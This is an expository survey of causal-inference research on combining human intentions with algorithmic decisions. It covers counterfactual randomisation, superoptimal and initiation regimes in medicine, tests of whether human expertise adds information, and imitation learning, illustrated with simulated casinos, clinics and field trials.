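Raghavan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, illustrate the benefit with a simulated drug court. A judge sends each offender to counselling or to peer support, and success means not reoffending within three months. Under the judge's own choices, 75% of high-risk offenders succeed but only 25% of low-risk ones. In a randomised trial, counselling succeeds 60% of the time in both groups. A policymaker with only these figures would leave the high-risk cases to the judge and send everyone else to counselling, for an overall success rate of 63%. Recording the judge's intention before randomising shows that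 the success rate rises to 75% if the policymaker follows that intention for high-risk offenders and does the opposite for low-risk ones.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can reach

Researchers in causal inference sort questions into three levels: what we see, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened had things gone differently. The reward from M2 among players heading for M1 belongs to the third level, because it combines a player's natural choice of one machine with the outcome of another. Researchers generally thought that no experiment could sample from this level, because a player who has used M1 can't go back and use M2 in the same state. They had to derive such quantities from other data, which works only in special cases, such as a choice between two actions.

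Counterfactual randomisation avoids the obstacle because players form their intentions before they play. A player can intend to use M1 and then use M2 instead, without playing twice.

Raghavan and Bareinboim determine which distributions an experiment can sample. They assume that a unit, such as a patient or a single play, can pass through each causal mechanism only once. They call a distribution realisable if some sequence of physical steps would produce random draws from it. To check whether a distribution is realisable, one lists every variable that the quantities of interest depend on, along with the conditions under which each must occur. If the same variable would have to occur under two different conditions, no experiment can sample the distribution, even if the experimenter can intervene separately on every link in the causal graph.

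The pair "intended machine, outcome on M2" passes this check. Adding the outcome the player would have had on M1 makes it fail, because one play would have to produce two outcomes. For the same reason, no experiment can sample a player's outcomes on both machines together.

Even when intentions are recorded, no experiment in the casino can determine what share of the players heading for M1 would lose there but win on M2. In the model described earlier, one random number determines the result on either machine, so anyone who would win on M1 would also win on M2, and the share is 45 − 15 = 30%. If each machine drew its own number, the share would be (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4) / 2 = 38.5%, but every possible experiment would give the same results as in the first model. This doesn't affect the intent-conditioned rule, which compares only averages, but a player could not prove that bad advice made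 them lose a particular game they would otherwise have won.

An experimenter can sometimes randomise an attribute for only one part of a system. Suppose auditors suspect that an automated speeding-ticket system penalises certain car colours. Lending drivers cars of random colours might also change how they drive, so Raghavan and Bareinboim suggest editing the colour in the video instead. The software then receives footage of a red car moving exactly as the original blue one did.

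The same idea improves decisions in another simulation, where a social-media user first logs in on a chosen device just to see which advertisements appear, and then decides which device to use for the evening. She stays within her own usage limit on 80% of days if she considers both the advertisements and her natural choice, 75% if she considers only her natural choice, 70% if she ignores both, and 65% if she does what she feels like.

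### What a wrong report costs

All of this depends on people deciding as they would if nobody were going to interrupt them, reporting that decision truthfully, and not changing their minds because someone asked. For instance, a gambler asked to name a machine might start thinking about the odds and choose differently.

Suppose that a share e of players in the greedy casino name the wrong machine, regardless of drink or lights. An adviser sends everyone to the machine they didn't name. Truthful players then win 45% of the time, but the others end up on the machine they had intended to play all along and win 15%. The overall win rate is

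0.45 × (1 − e) + 0.15 × e = 0.45 − 0.30e.

If a tenth of the reports are wrong, players win 42% of the time, and if a quarter are wrong, they win 37.5% of the time. At e = 0.5 they win 30% of the time, no more than they would on a fixed machine. Above e = 0.5, the adviser would do better to follow the reports than to oppose them.

The win rate also depends on who makes the errors. Switching machines changes a sober player's chance of winning by 40 percentage points and a drunk player's by only 20. If all the wrong reports came from sober players, the win rate would be 0.45 − 0.40e, and if they all came from drunk players, it would be 0.45 − 0.20e.

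A learner that estimates rewards separately for each report is safer than an adviser who always recommends the opposite of the report. With an error rate of e = 0.2, people who report M1 win 21% of the time on M1 and 39% on M2. These win rates also apply to the next person who reports M1, if the error rate stays the same. Once the learner has learned them, it does no worse on average than the best fixed machine. But it may do worse than leaving people alone. In the mirrored casino, players who follow their own inclination win 45% of the time, while those who follow their reports win with probability only 0.45 − 0.30e.

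With wrong reports, half of the reward table also can't be filled in from the casino floor data. Players on the floor win 15% of the time with the machine they intend to play, but players assigned the machine they report win 21% of the time. This comparison is a useful check, because players who report M1 and then happen to be assigned M1 should win as often as those who choose it on an ordinary evening. If they don't, some reports may be wrong, the question may have changed people's intentions, or an action may work differently when someone else picks it. If wrong reports are the only problem, their frequency can be calculated from the gap as (0.21 − 0.15) / 0.30 = 0.20.

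Experimenters can also give people a reason to answer carefully. When a fair coin decides the assignment, the answer has no effect on what the person gets. Kaji (2026), in *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs*, proves that if naming an option raises the chance of getting it by any amount, naming one's true favourite is strictly best. If naming M1 gives a player a 60% chance of M1, then someone who wants M1 but names M2 cuts their chance of getting it to 40%. Assignment is still random among people who name the same option, so the comparison remains fair. A 60:40 split raises the variance of the estimated difference by only about 4% compared with an even split.

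The tilt rewards people for naming the option they would most like to receive, which may differ from the one they would have picked on a hunch. In the casino, the hunch is what is informative. Kaji also shows that no such lottery can give people a strict incentive to reveal how they rank the options below their favourite.

Kaji designed this procedure for trials in which people don't receive what the experimenter assigned. In an Ethiopian trial of microfinance and family planning, 3,174 household observations came from communities assigned to family planning alone, but 1,217 of these were from communities that received both programmes. Comparing the assigned groups therefore mixes several effects. Under Kaji's procedure, people who decline their assignment can have only the option they reported as their favourite. Researchers can then estimate how the favourite compares with each alternative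 among people who would accept that alternative.

### Other ways to learn about intentions

As the previous section showed, a trial and records of free choices are enough when there are only two actions. Nobody has to be asked what they intend to do, so wrong answers can't introduce errors.

Preference trials, which go back to a two-stage design that Rücker proposed in 1989, collect both kinds of data in one study. Researchers randomly assign each participant either to a standard trial or to a group whose members choose their own treatment, so the two groups are comparable. Medical researchers have mostly used these trials to test whether having a choice itself improves health.

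*Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2019) extends the design to more than two treatments and applies it to the effects of partisan news media. Participants state a preference and are then randomly assigned to the trial or to the free choice. The free-choice group shows how often people pick what they said they preferred. If stated preferences are an imperfect guide to choices, the data may only narrow each group's average effect to a range, and the paper derives the tightest range possible. It also provides a way to check how much the conclusions depend on stated preferences being a good guide.

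An experimenter can also record what several people would do in the same case. Suppose two hidden conditions each affect half of all patients, independently. Treatment A cures 80% of patients who have both conditions or neither, and 20% of the rest. Treatment B cures 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. One doctor senses the first condition and intends A whenever it is present, and a second doctor does the same with the second condition. Knowing only one doctor's intention doesn't help in choosing a treatment, because both treatments cure 50% of patients whatever that doctor intends. But the doctors agree exactly when a patient has both conditions or neither, so giving A when they agree and B when they disagree cures 80%. The drawback is that this method can require a lot of data. With two treatments and five doctors, there are 32 combinations of intentions, each with two rewards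 to estimate.

| Design | What the experimenter records | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Trial plus free choices | Assigned actions in one group, chosen actions in the other | Every intent-specific reward with two actions, but not with more |
| Preference trial | The same, plus a stated preference | A range for each group's average effect, or an exact value if stated preferences are a good enough guide |
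| Counterfactual randomisation | Intended and realised action for each person | Every intent-specific reward, for any number of actions |
| Several decision-makers | Everyone's intended action and the realised one | Rewards for each combination of intentions |

### Testing whether judgement adds anything

Interrupting doctors takes up their time, so a hospital might first want to know whether their judgement draws on information missing from its records. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that needs only past cases, with the recorded features, the expert's decision and the outcome for each.

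1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors in these pairs.
3. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the expert relied only on the recorded features, chance determined which case in a matched pair got which decision, so shuffling the decisions within pairs should not change the number of errors on average. If shuffling nearly always adds errors, the expert must have known something else about the cases. The test doesn't require a model of how the expert thinks.

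Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine characteristics such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was readmitted within 30 days.

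| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome admitted | Other patients discharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The test shows that the physicians had information that the score lacks. A hospital would lose that information if it replaced their decisions with a cut-off of 1, even though the cut-off misses almost as few serious cases and admits fewer patients unnecessarily. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the physicians' decisions would change the number of errors. In 42 of these, the physicians had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and discharged the one who didn't. None of the 1,000 shuffled data sets did as well as the real decisions. This may be because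 physicians can ask patients whether they take blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but don't count towards the score.

The evidence that the physicians know something extra is strong, but it comes from a small fraction of the pairs, so it doesn't show that the extra knowledge is worth much. The test can also miss real expertise. With only 100 pairs, six were informative, and the result (5 to 1, p = 0.061) would not have met the usual threshold.

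A larger problem arises when a decision changes the outcome it is supposed to predict. Alur and colleagues treat each admission as a prediction, and they warn that their method doesn't allow for this. The problem is smaller in these hospitals because a specialist, rather than the emergency physician, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs an urgent procedure.

In the casino, however, the test would fail. Players win 15% of the time on whichever machine they choose, so choices and outcomes are unrelated, and shuffling the choices would change nothing. A researcher would conclude that the players' inclinations carry no information, although a player's inclination always reveals which machine is better. The mirrored casino would produce the same null result, with a win rate of 45%.

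Counterfactual randomisation solves this by letting a researcher compare people who took the same action but intended different ones. Of the players assigned to M1, those who intended to play it win 15% of the time and the others win 45%. With about 33 players in each group, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. If a quarter of the reported intentions were wrong, the rates would move to 22.5% and 37.5%, and the researcher would need about 140 players in each group for the same chance of detecting the gap.

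### Information that changes no decision

Even real information may be useless for choosing an action, as the doctors' intentions were in the clinic example. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) propose measuring usefulness directly in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. They take the action that is best without the human's opinion and calculate how much would be lost by sticking with it once the opinion is taken into account. They call this loss boundary regret and prove that its average equals the value of consulting the human.

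The casino illustrates the identity. An adviser who doesn't know players' intentions might send everyone to M1. This is the right advice for players who intended M2, but those who intended M1 win 15% of the time instead of 45%, a loss of 30 percentage points. They make up half of all players, so the average loss is 15 points, which equals the intent-conditioned rule's gain over a fixed machine.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions. For each radiologist, they treated the majority view of the other four as the truth, so "expertise" here means predicting what most of one's colleagues would say. The radiologists' readings greatly improved an image classifier's predictions. Whether they would also change a decision depended on the relative importance of false positives and false negatives.

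Suppose the classifier puts the chance of disease at 30% and a radiologist's reading raises it to 70%. If treating a healthy patient is as bad as missing a sick one, treatment is justified when the chance of disease is above 50%, so the reading changes the decision. If treating a healthy patient is five times as bad, treatment is justified only above about 83%, and the decision is not to treat with or without the reading.

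With equal costs, the readings that improved predictions more also tended to be more valuable for decisions in all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. With the five-to-one costs, 18 of the 25 combinations had no decision value. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, an average of 97.4% had no decision value. A hospital that used the Alur test to decide which cases to send to a human could therefore use its doctors' time on cases where their knowledge improves the prediction without improving the decision.

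### When households choose for themselves

The casino, the drug court and the social-media user are all invented. *Choosing Who Chooses*, by Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2022), provides field evidence that people's own choices can carry information about their gains. In the summer of 2020, the economists ran a trial with 3,870 Japanese households. Participants in a rebate programme received 100 yen for every kilowatt-hour they saved on afternoons in one week of August, compared with their usage in July. Chance placed each household in one of three groups:

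- 1,577 households stayed out of the programme;
- 1,486 households were enrolled automatically;
- 807 households could sign up if they wished, and 300 of them (37%) did.

This has the same structure as a preference trial. When the only options are joining or not joining, the groups together show the average effect both on households that would sign up and on those that wouldn't, so no one needs to state an intention.

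An early draft of *Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?* (2021) reports that automatic enrolment cut peak electricity use by 0.097 log points, or about 9%. Offering households the option to sign up cut it by 0.052 log points on average across the whole group, of whom 37% signed up. This implies a reduction of 0.052 / 0.37 = 0.14 for those who signed up, and (0.097 − 0.052) / 0.63 = 0.07 for the rest if they had been enrolled. On these estimates, the households that volunteered saved about twice as much as the others would have, though the difference between the 0.097 and 0.052 reductions was significant only at the 10% level.

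The later version measures the benefit to society: the value of the electricity saved minus the cost of running the programme, which was about 291 yen per enrolled household. Some households save too little to cover that cost. These are the estimated gains per household from different policies:

| Policy | Gain per household (yen) |
|---|---|
| Enrol everyone | 120.7 |
| Let everyone choose | 180.6 |
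| Enrol or exclude households based on their characteristics | 186.4 |
| Enrol, exclude or let choose, based on characteristics | 477.0 |

The first two gains are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The last is significantly larger than all the others. It comes from an algorithm that used income, past electricity use and survey answers to decide which households to enroll (31%), exclude (24%) or let choose (45%). Among households that it let choose, those who would sign up produced an average gain of 2,203 yen, while enrolling the others would have lost 742 yen each. Among households that it enrolled automatically, those who wouldn't have signed up still produced a gain of 600 yen, which would have been lost if they had been given a choice.

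As with the judge in the drug court, the value of an inclination varies between groups, and recorded characteristics can help identify where to rely on it. When an algorithm searches for profitable groups, estimates of its success tend to be too high. Ida and colleagues corrected for this with artificial test data, but they did not try the finished policy on new households.

The economists' estimates for people who would and wouldn't sign up also assume that the programme works equally well whether a household joins voluntarily or not. This could be wrong because someone who takes the trouble to apply might feel more committed to saving electricity. The economists found no statistical sign that the assumption fails, although their test can't rule that out. They also measured the benefit to society, which may not be what the households had in mind. Most households didn't apply even though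 the rebate could only add to their income, perhaps because they didn't want the bother.

How an offer is described may affect who accepts it. A donor who gives 100 yen with a one-to-one match spends 100 yen and delivers 200 yen to the charity, as does a donor who gives 200 yen and gets half back. *Rebate versus Matching, Again* (2026) found that these two offers attracted different people. Matching raised the amount the charity received by 322.5 yen among those who opted in, compared with an average of 236.0 yen across all participants. The rebate raised it by 177.4 yen among those who opted in, compared with 210.0 yen across all participants. The difference for the rebate could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the people who chose the rebate were those who would respond to it most.

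## Combining human intentions with a learned policy over time

Unlike a gambler's play on a slot machine, a treatment can change a patient's condition at the next visit, so software that plans a course of treatment has to weigh today's result against later ones. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) study this problem in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, using a simulated physician who sees the same patient at regular visits.

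At each visit the physician measures the patient's corticosteroid (a hormone), which is either low or high, and then gives a drug or withholds it. Afterwards the patient is either healthy or not. The physician also notices the patient's mood and knows whether the patient is rich or poor. The hospital's software sees the hormone level but, for privacy reasons, not the mood or the wealth. The physician follows the rule

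X' = S XOR M XOR E,

where S = 1 is a high hormone level, M = 1 a negative mood, E = 1 poverty and X' = 1 the drug. Mood and wealth are each a fresh coin flip at every visit. Averaging the paper's reward table over them gives these chances that the patient is healthy:

| Hormone level | Physician's choice | Same treatment for everyone | Opposite of physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 55% | 85% |
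| High | 15% | 45% | 75% |

As in the greedy casino, the two treatments tie on average and the physician always picks the worse one. These are the total rewards from the simulation:

| Who decides | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Physician | 4,649 |
| Coin flip | 12,147 |
| Software alone | 12,162 |
| Software that knows the physician's intention | 19,650 |

The software had a perfect model of the probability of every result for each hormone level and treatment, so more data could not have helped it. Using earlier visits didn't help either, because they contain no information about today's mood and wealth. A planner that used the whole history scored 12,164.

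On its own, the software can improve outcomes only by steering the hormone level, since patients do 10 percentage points better when it is low. A low level stays low 90% of the time without the drug and 70% with it, while a high level falls 80% of the time with the drug and 30% without it. According to the paper's tables, giving the drug only when the level is high should raise the long-run share of healthy visits from 52% to 54%, a little more than the simulated totals suggest. Doing the opposite of what the physician intends raises it to 82%. Software that could see mood and wealth directly would choose the same treatments, so here the intention fully substitutes for the missing data.

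### Making the intention part of the state

Researchers usually model planning problems like this as Markov decision processes, in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy for the software alone, π(x | s), gives the probability of each action x in state s. Zhang and Bareinboim add the intended action x' to the state, so the policy becomes π(x | s, x').

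The software then needs two sets of numbers for every combination of state, intention and action: the average reward, and the probabilities of the next state and the next intention. It can estimate both by randomising within intentions, as before, but separately for each state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s, x', x) = R(s, x', x) + γ · E[the highest Q available at the next step].

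Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the example uses 0.99. Standard algorithms solve this equation by starting from rough values and updating them repeatedly.

Suppose the patient's hormone level is high and the physician intends to give the drug. Withholding it raises the chance of being healthy today from 15% to 75%, but lowers the chance of a low hormone level next time from 80% to 30%. A low level adds 0.10 expected healthy visits immediately and about 0.13 in total, because it tends to last. Withholding the drug therefore gains 0.60 expected healthy visits now and loses about 0.5 × 0.13 ≈ 0.07 later. In this example, opposing the physician is always better.

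The guarantee for single decisions carries over to sequences of decisions, since the software can still ignore the intention or go along with it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this in their monograph and illustrate it with a shop manager who decides whether to restock. Going against the manager earns 0.9 per step on average, and going along earns 0.1. The best possible total is 9, which implies a discount factor of 0.9. Their table of Q values gives 1 for going along with the manager, but that is the total from doing so forever. Going along once and then following the best rule would earn 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2.

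Old records also speed up learning here. When Zhang and Bareinboim had the software learn the physician example from scratch, it earned a reward of about 79 per episode with intentions and 50 without. Starting with 5,000 records of the physician's decisions did not change the final reward, but it cut learning time from 25 episodes to two.

### When the current intention is not enough

Adding the intention to the state works in this example because today's mood and wealth do not affect the hormone level the physician has already measured. If a hidden cause influences both the current state and the intention, adding the intention may not be enough.

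Suppose that a tiring journey to the clinic and a negative mood both incline the physician to prescribe. The journey also raises the patient's hormone level, but only the mood affects how well the drug works. If the hormone level was low last time and is high today, the journey was probably tiring, which is enough to explain the physician's intention to prescribe. If the level was high last time as well, a tiring journey is less likely, and the same intention is stronger evidence of a negative mood. The software therefore needs a record of the previous visit to interpret the intention.

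In this case, software that ignored the physician could still plan from the current hormone level alone, so using the intention makes planning harder. Zhang and Bareinboim warn in *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the work, that this is easy to overlook. An engineer might miss this by reasoning that the intention can simply be added to the state because it depends only on the current state and fresh hidden causes.

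The solution is to treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. The software keeps a probability for every possible combination of observed and hidden conditions, and updates it after each new state and intention. This requires far more computation, because the planner has to find an action for every possible set of probabilities. Exact solutions are generally infeasible, but good approximations exist.

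This approach is also needed when hidden causes persist from one visit to the next. The physician example unrealistically redraws the patient's wealth at every visit, so this problem does not arise there. If mood and wealth both stayed the same, the software could infer from a few results which treatment suits the patient. The physician's intention would then be useful mainly at the start.

### When the software can do without the human

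Zhang and Bareinboim also prove that if no hidden cause influences the human's choice, the best policy without the human is as good as the best policy with them. A physician who decided from the hormone level alone, perhaps with some random variation, would have no information that the software lacks. The software could replace the physician with a simulation that draws an intention with the right probabilities for each state and then applies the same rule:

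π(x | s) = sum over x' of P(x' | s) · π(x | s, x').

This earns the same reward, because a simulated intention is as uninformative about the hidden causes as the real one was.

The converse is not true, although the paper calls human advice "indispensable" whenever it contains some information about hidden conditions. In the earlier clinic example, the doctor's choice depends on the patient's hidden age, yet the best treatment is the same whatever the doctor intends. A hidden cause behind the choice is a reason to check whether the human is worth consulting, but it doesn't guarantee that they are.

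### A budget for consultations

Consulting the physician at every hospital visit saves none of the physician's time, so Zhang and Bareinboim consider software that may consult the human in at most a set share of steps. At each step, the software decides from the current state whether to ask. It follows the rule π(x | s, x') if it asks and π(x | s) if it doesn't.

To find the best policy, the planner calculates how often each combination of state, intention, action and consultation should occur, giving later steps less weight. Without a budget, this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The budget adds a linear constraint. But the software also must not use the human's intention without consulting them, so neither the decision to consult nor an action taken without consulting may depend on the intention. These two conditions involve ratios of the unknowns, so the problem needs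 slower, more specialised methods.

| Maximum share of steps with a consultation | Total reward | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12,162 | 0% |
| 10% | 13,023 | 11% |
| 50% | 15,580 | 46% |
| 90% | 18,736 | 88% |
| 100% | 19,650 | 100% |

In this example, the gain is roughly proportional to the budget because knowing the intention raises the chance of a healthy visit by 30 percentage points whether the hormone level is low or high. No visit is a better time to ask than any other, so software that consulted the physician at random would do about as well. If the intention mattered in only a tenth of cases, and the software could recognise them, a 10% budget could capture the whole benefit.

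The software has to recognise those cases from what it observes. Bareinboim and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car might ask for the driver's input during no more than 10% of the journey. That input would be most useful when the driver has noticed something the sensors missed, but then the car may have no reason to ask.

### Superoptimal regimes

Medical statisticians have developed a similar approach. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, consider a single choice between two treatments. An ordinary optimal regime picks the treatment with the best average result among patients with the same recorded characteristics L, such as age and test results. Their superoptimal regime also uses the doctor's intention:

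choose the treatment a with the highest E[Y_a | X = x', L = l].

This is the intent-conditioned rule, applied separately to each group of similar patients. It does at least as well as the optimal regime in every group, and at least as well on average as the doctors' own decisions. The optimal regime may do worse on average than the doctors if they know something that isn't in L.

Three conditions are enough to work out the superoptimal regime from records of doctors' decisions:

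- consistency, meaning that a treatment works the same way whoever chooses it;
- positivity, meaning that some patients in every group get each treatment;
- a way to estimate the average result of each treatment in each group, E[Y_a | L = l].

The two-treatment identity then supplies the missing rewards. The averages could come from a randomised trial in the same population, or from an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing who gets treated.

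Researchers often derive an optimal regime from hospital records by assuming that the records include every confounder. Stensrud and colleagues point out that if this assumption is correct, a doctor's intention adds nothing, and the superoptimal and optimal regimes are identical. But if a doctor rightly objects that the algorithm lacks important information, the assumption was wrong, and the algorithm may not be optimal even for the data it uses.

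For each group of patients, the superoptimal regime gives one of three instructions: follow the algorithm, follow your own judgement, or do the opposite of what you intended. The third may be a sign that something needs investigating. In the 19th century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that women sent to prestigious teaching wards were more likely to die of childbed fever. A superoptimal regime would have sent them elsewhere. Semmelweis found that doctors were coming from autopsies with unwashed hands, and handwashing was a better remedy than redirecting patients.

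The method can sometimes give an answer for one group when the average effect is unknown. In a trial in northern Sumatra, researchers offered vitamin A for young children in randomly chosen villages. Not every child there took it, so the data only show that giving it to everyone would change the survival rate by between −19.5 and +0.5 percentage points. But children in the other villages had no access to it, so any difference between the two sets of villages must come from the children who took it. Vitamin A raised survival by 0.32 percentage points among children who would take it if offered. For the rest, the effect could be from −33 to +0.7 points.

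Stensrud and colleagues also analysed resampled records of 13,011 patients whom UK hospitals assessed for intensive care in 2010 and 2011. The treatment was admission within four hours, which 10,478 received. The recorded characteristics were age, sex and an organ failure score, and the instrument was whether the unit had more or fewer occupied beds than usual.

| Rule | Estimated seven-day survival | 95% confidence interval |
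|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 85–86% |
| Optimal regime | 93% | 40–100% |
| Superoptimal regime | 97% | 77–100% |
| Superoptimal regime that also uses bed occupancy | 98% | 77–100% |

Bed occupancy can make an intention more informative. A doctor who admits everyone on quiet days but only the sickest patients on busy days reveals more about a patient's condition by admitting them on a busy day.

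The estimates are in the expected order, but the intervals are too wide to show that any of the regimes would do better than the doctors. The analysis also assumes that a crowded unit affects survival only by delaying admission, which would be wrong if crowding also made care worse. Some patients waited because there was no bed, so the recorded action is not always what the doctor wanted. A doctor who is later asked "would you admit this patient promptly?" might ignore the shortage and answer differently from the doctors in the data.

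Intentions can also change once people know how an algorithm uses them. If a study finds that doctors choose the wrong treatment for some group of patients, those doctors may start to intend the other one. An algorithm that still chose the opposite of what they intend would then pick the wrong treatment. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking doctors what they would have intended if they hadn't seen the study, though doctors may struggle to answer accurately.

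### Following people until it pays to switch

The problem grows when an algorithm asks for intentions repeatedly, because people who expect to be overruled have little reason to choose carefully. Even a conscientious doctor may struggle to say what they would do next for a patient whose last three treatments the algorithm chose. Ordinary medical records don't help, because they don't show what doctors would intend after an algorithm has intervened.

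*Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* proposes letting people's own decisions stand until it pays to override one, after which the algorithm stays in charge. An initiation regime works as follows:

1. At each step, the doctor makes a decision as usual.
2. The algorithm compares two expected totals: one from letting the decision stand, with the option of stepping in later, and one from overriding it now.
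3. The first time that overriding is better, the algorithm takes over. It makes all later decisions from the recorded history, including the doctor's decisions up to that point, and asks for no more intentions.

The switch can come at a different time for each patient, or never. The best initiation regime does at least as well on average as the doctors alone and the best algorithm that ignores them:

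E[R, initiation] ≥ max(E[R, doctors], E[R, algorithm]),

where R is the total reward. This holds because the available rules include never stepping in, which reproduces the doctors' decisions, and ignoring the doctor from the start, which reproduces the algorithm's. By the same reasoning, a superoptimal regime that uses truthful intentions at every step does at least as well as an initiation regime.

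The approach makes most sense when doctors know important things early on that the records don't show, and the records become more informative later. At first, a doctor may notice frailty or subtle symptoms that nobody writes down, but after some weeks the records show how the patient has responded. In a 1998 trial of computer-assisted dosing for anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots), physicians chose the doses for 79% of the computer group's patients during the first three weeks. The computer group's clotting measurements were closer to target than those of patients whose physicians did all the dosing. But the trial had no group that used the computer from the first day, so it can't show whether waiting helped.

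Learning an initiation regime takes more data than learning a superoptimal regime for one decision. A trial and a record of free choices are no longer enough, because everyone in an ordinary trial gets random treatments from the first step and nobody follows a doctor for a while before switching. A sequential-entry trial adds these cases by moving some of the people who are still following their doctors into the randomised part at each step. With two options per decision, this requires seven groups for two decisions and 31 for four, compared with four and 16 in an ordinary sequential trial. The two-treatment identity recovers the average rewards for each intention at the moment of switching, so nobody has to state an intention during the study.

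The paper's case study concerns chronic lower back pain. It is modelled on a trial of 630 patients who first received either the drug duloxetine or enhanced self-care. Three months later they received either exercise with manual therapy or a form of psychotherapy. The real trial didn't record what physicians would have recommended, so the case study uses simulated data: 630 trial participants and 1,000 patients whose physicians chose for them. The outcome is a score for pain and its effect on daily life, reversed so that higher is better. These are the average scores on 20,000 new simulated patients, with regimes learned from a sequential-entry design:

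| Rule | Original simulation | Modified simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 9.80 | 8.64 |
| Best algorithm without intentions | 9.88 | 10.55 |
| Initiation regime | 10.10 | 11.23 |

The modified version changes only how the hidden cause alters the treatments' effects. The confidence intervals extend about 0.05 on either side of each average, so the differences are not due to chance. However, three of the averages are above 10, the top of the real scale, so the gains can't be read as points of pain relief. The estimators also had the correct form for the simulated data, an advantage that a real study wouldn't have.

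### The cost of switching only once

With only two decisions, as in the back-pain study, an algorithm that steps in once loses little compared with one that consults the person every time. Over many decisions it can lose a great deal. In the physician example, an initiation regime would go against the physician's choice at the first visit and then continue without consulting the physician. Based on the long-run averages, about 2.2 of ten visits would be healthy under the physician, 5.4 under the software alone, 5.7 under the initiation regime and 8.2 if the software consulted the physician every time. If the physician's choices were always right instead, the initiation regime would never switch and would also reach 8.2. Initiation regimes therefore suit people whose judgement is worth following for a while, but make poor use of judgement that is consistently wrong.

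Whether consulting people repeatedly is better depends on how quickly their reports become less accurate, which has to be measured. In the physician example, if a share e of the reports were wrong, opposing the report every time would give a healthy result in about 82 − 60e percent of visits, or 67% if a quarter of the reports were wrong. More than 40% would have to be wrong before switching once was better over ten visits. Where intentions add only a little, as in the original back-pain simulation, a much smaller loss of accuracy could cancel the benefit.

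Switching once also changes the doctor's incentives without removing them entirely. Until the algorithm takes over, the doctor's decisions take effect, so the doctor has good reason to make them carefully. But a doctor who learns which decisions trigger the takeover might avoid them in order to stay in charge. The algorithm would then be following a doctor who no longer decides the way the doctors in its data did.

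## Copying a demonstrator who sees more than the learner

The intent-conditioned rule needs a record of how people's actions turned out, which demonstrations usually lack. Without that record, a learner can still copy the demonstrators, but it may earn less than they do, as the two casinos show.

In both casinos, half of the players choose M1 and half choose M2. A cloner that can't see the drinks or the lights therefore learns to pick between the machines at random, with equal probability. It chooses each machine exactly as often as the players do, but its choices don't depend on the drinks and the lights, so it wins as often as the inspectors' recruits did.

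| | Greedy casino | Mirrored casino |
|---|---|---|
| Players who choose M1 | 50% | 50% |
| Cloner's plays on M1 | 50% | 50% |
| Players' win rate | 15% | 45% |
| Cloner's win rate | 30% | 30% |
| Imitation gap | −15 points | +15 points |

In the greedy casino, the cloner wins twice as often as the players because it doesn't copy the habit that the casino exploits. In the mirrored casino, it wins a third less often than the players for the same reason. More demonstrations wouldn't change either result, because the cloner already has the frequencies right. Seeing only the drinks wouldn't help either, because sober and drunk players both choose each machine half of the time. A cloner that saw both the drinks and the lights would reproduce every choice, and would win 15% of the time in the greedy casino and 45% in the mirrored one.

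### When a copy performs as well as the original

Zhang and colleagues worked out when copying is guaranteed to match the expert's results. Their condition uses a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. First delete the arrows that leave the action X. Any remaining connection between X and the outcome Y is then due to something other than the action's own effect, such as a common cause. If some set Z of variables that the learner observes blocks all of these connections, the learner should copy how the expert acts given Z:

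π(x | z) = P(x | z).

This is the imitation backdoor condition. When it holds, the expert's choice carries no further information about the hidden causes of the outcome among cases with the same z. Action x therefore works as well for the learner as it did for the expert, and the learner's average outcome is

sum over z and x of P(z) · P(x | z) · E[Y | x, z] = E[Y],

which is the expert's average. Nobody has to record Y or write down a formula for it. If no set Z qualifies, no policy calculated from the demonstrations will match the expert in every model that fits the graph. In the casinos no set qualifies, because the learner sees neither the drinks nor the lights.

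An extra observation can make copying possible. In an example from Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, a driver reacts to car horns, which the recordings leave out. Whether a horn sounds depends on the cars in front, behind and to the side, and so does the right action:

nearby cars → horn → driver's action → outcome, and nearby cars → outcome.

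F, B and S represent the three positions, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn is F XOR B XOR S, which is also the right action. The driver's action equals the horn, so the driver is always right. A learner with cameras on all three positions can work out what the driver heard and is also always right. Without the side camera, the learner sees only F and B, and every policy based on them is right half the time.

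An extra observation can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a road where a car in the left lane brakes in response to the tail light ahead and to the weather. The driver reacts to the same light, and the weather also affects the outcome:

driver's action ← tail light → neighbour's braking ← weather → outcome.

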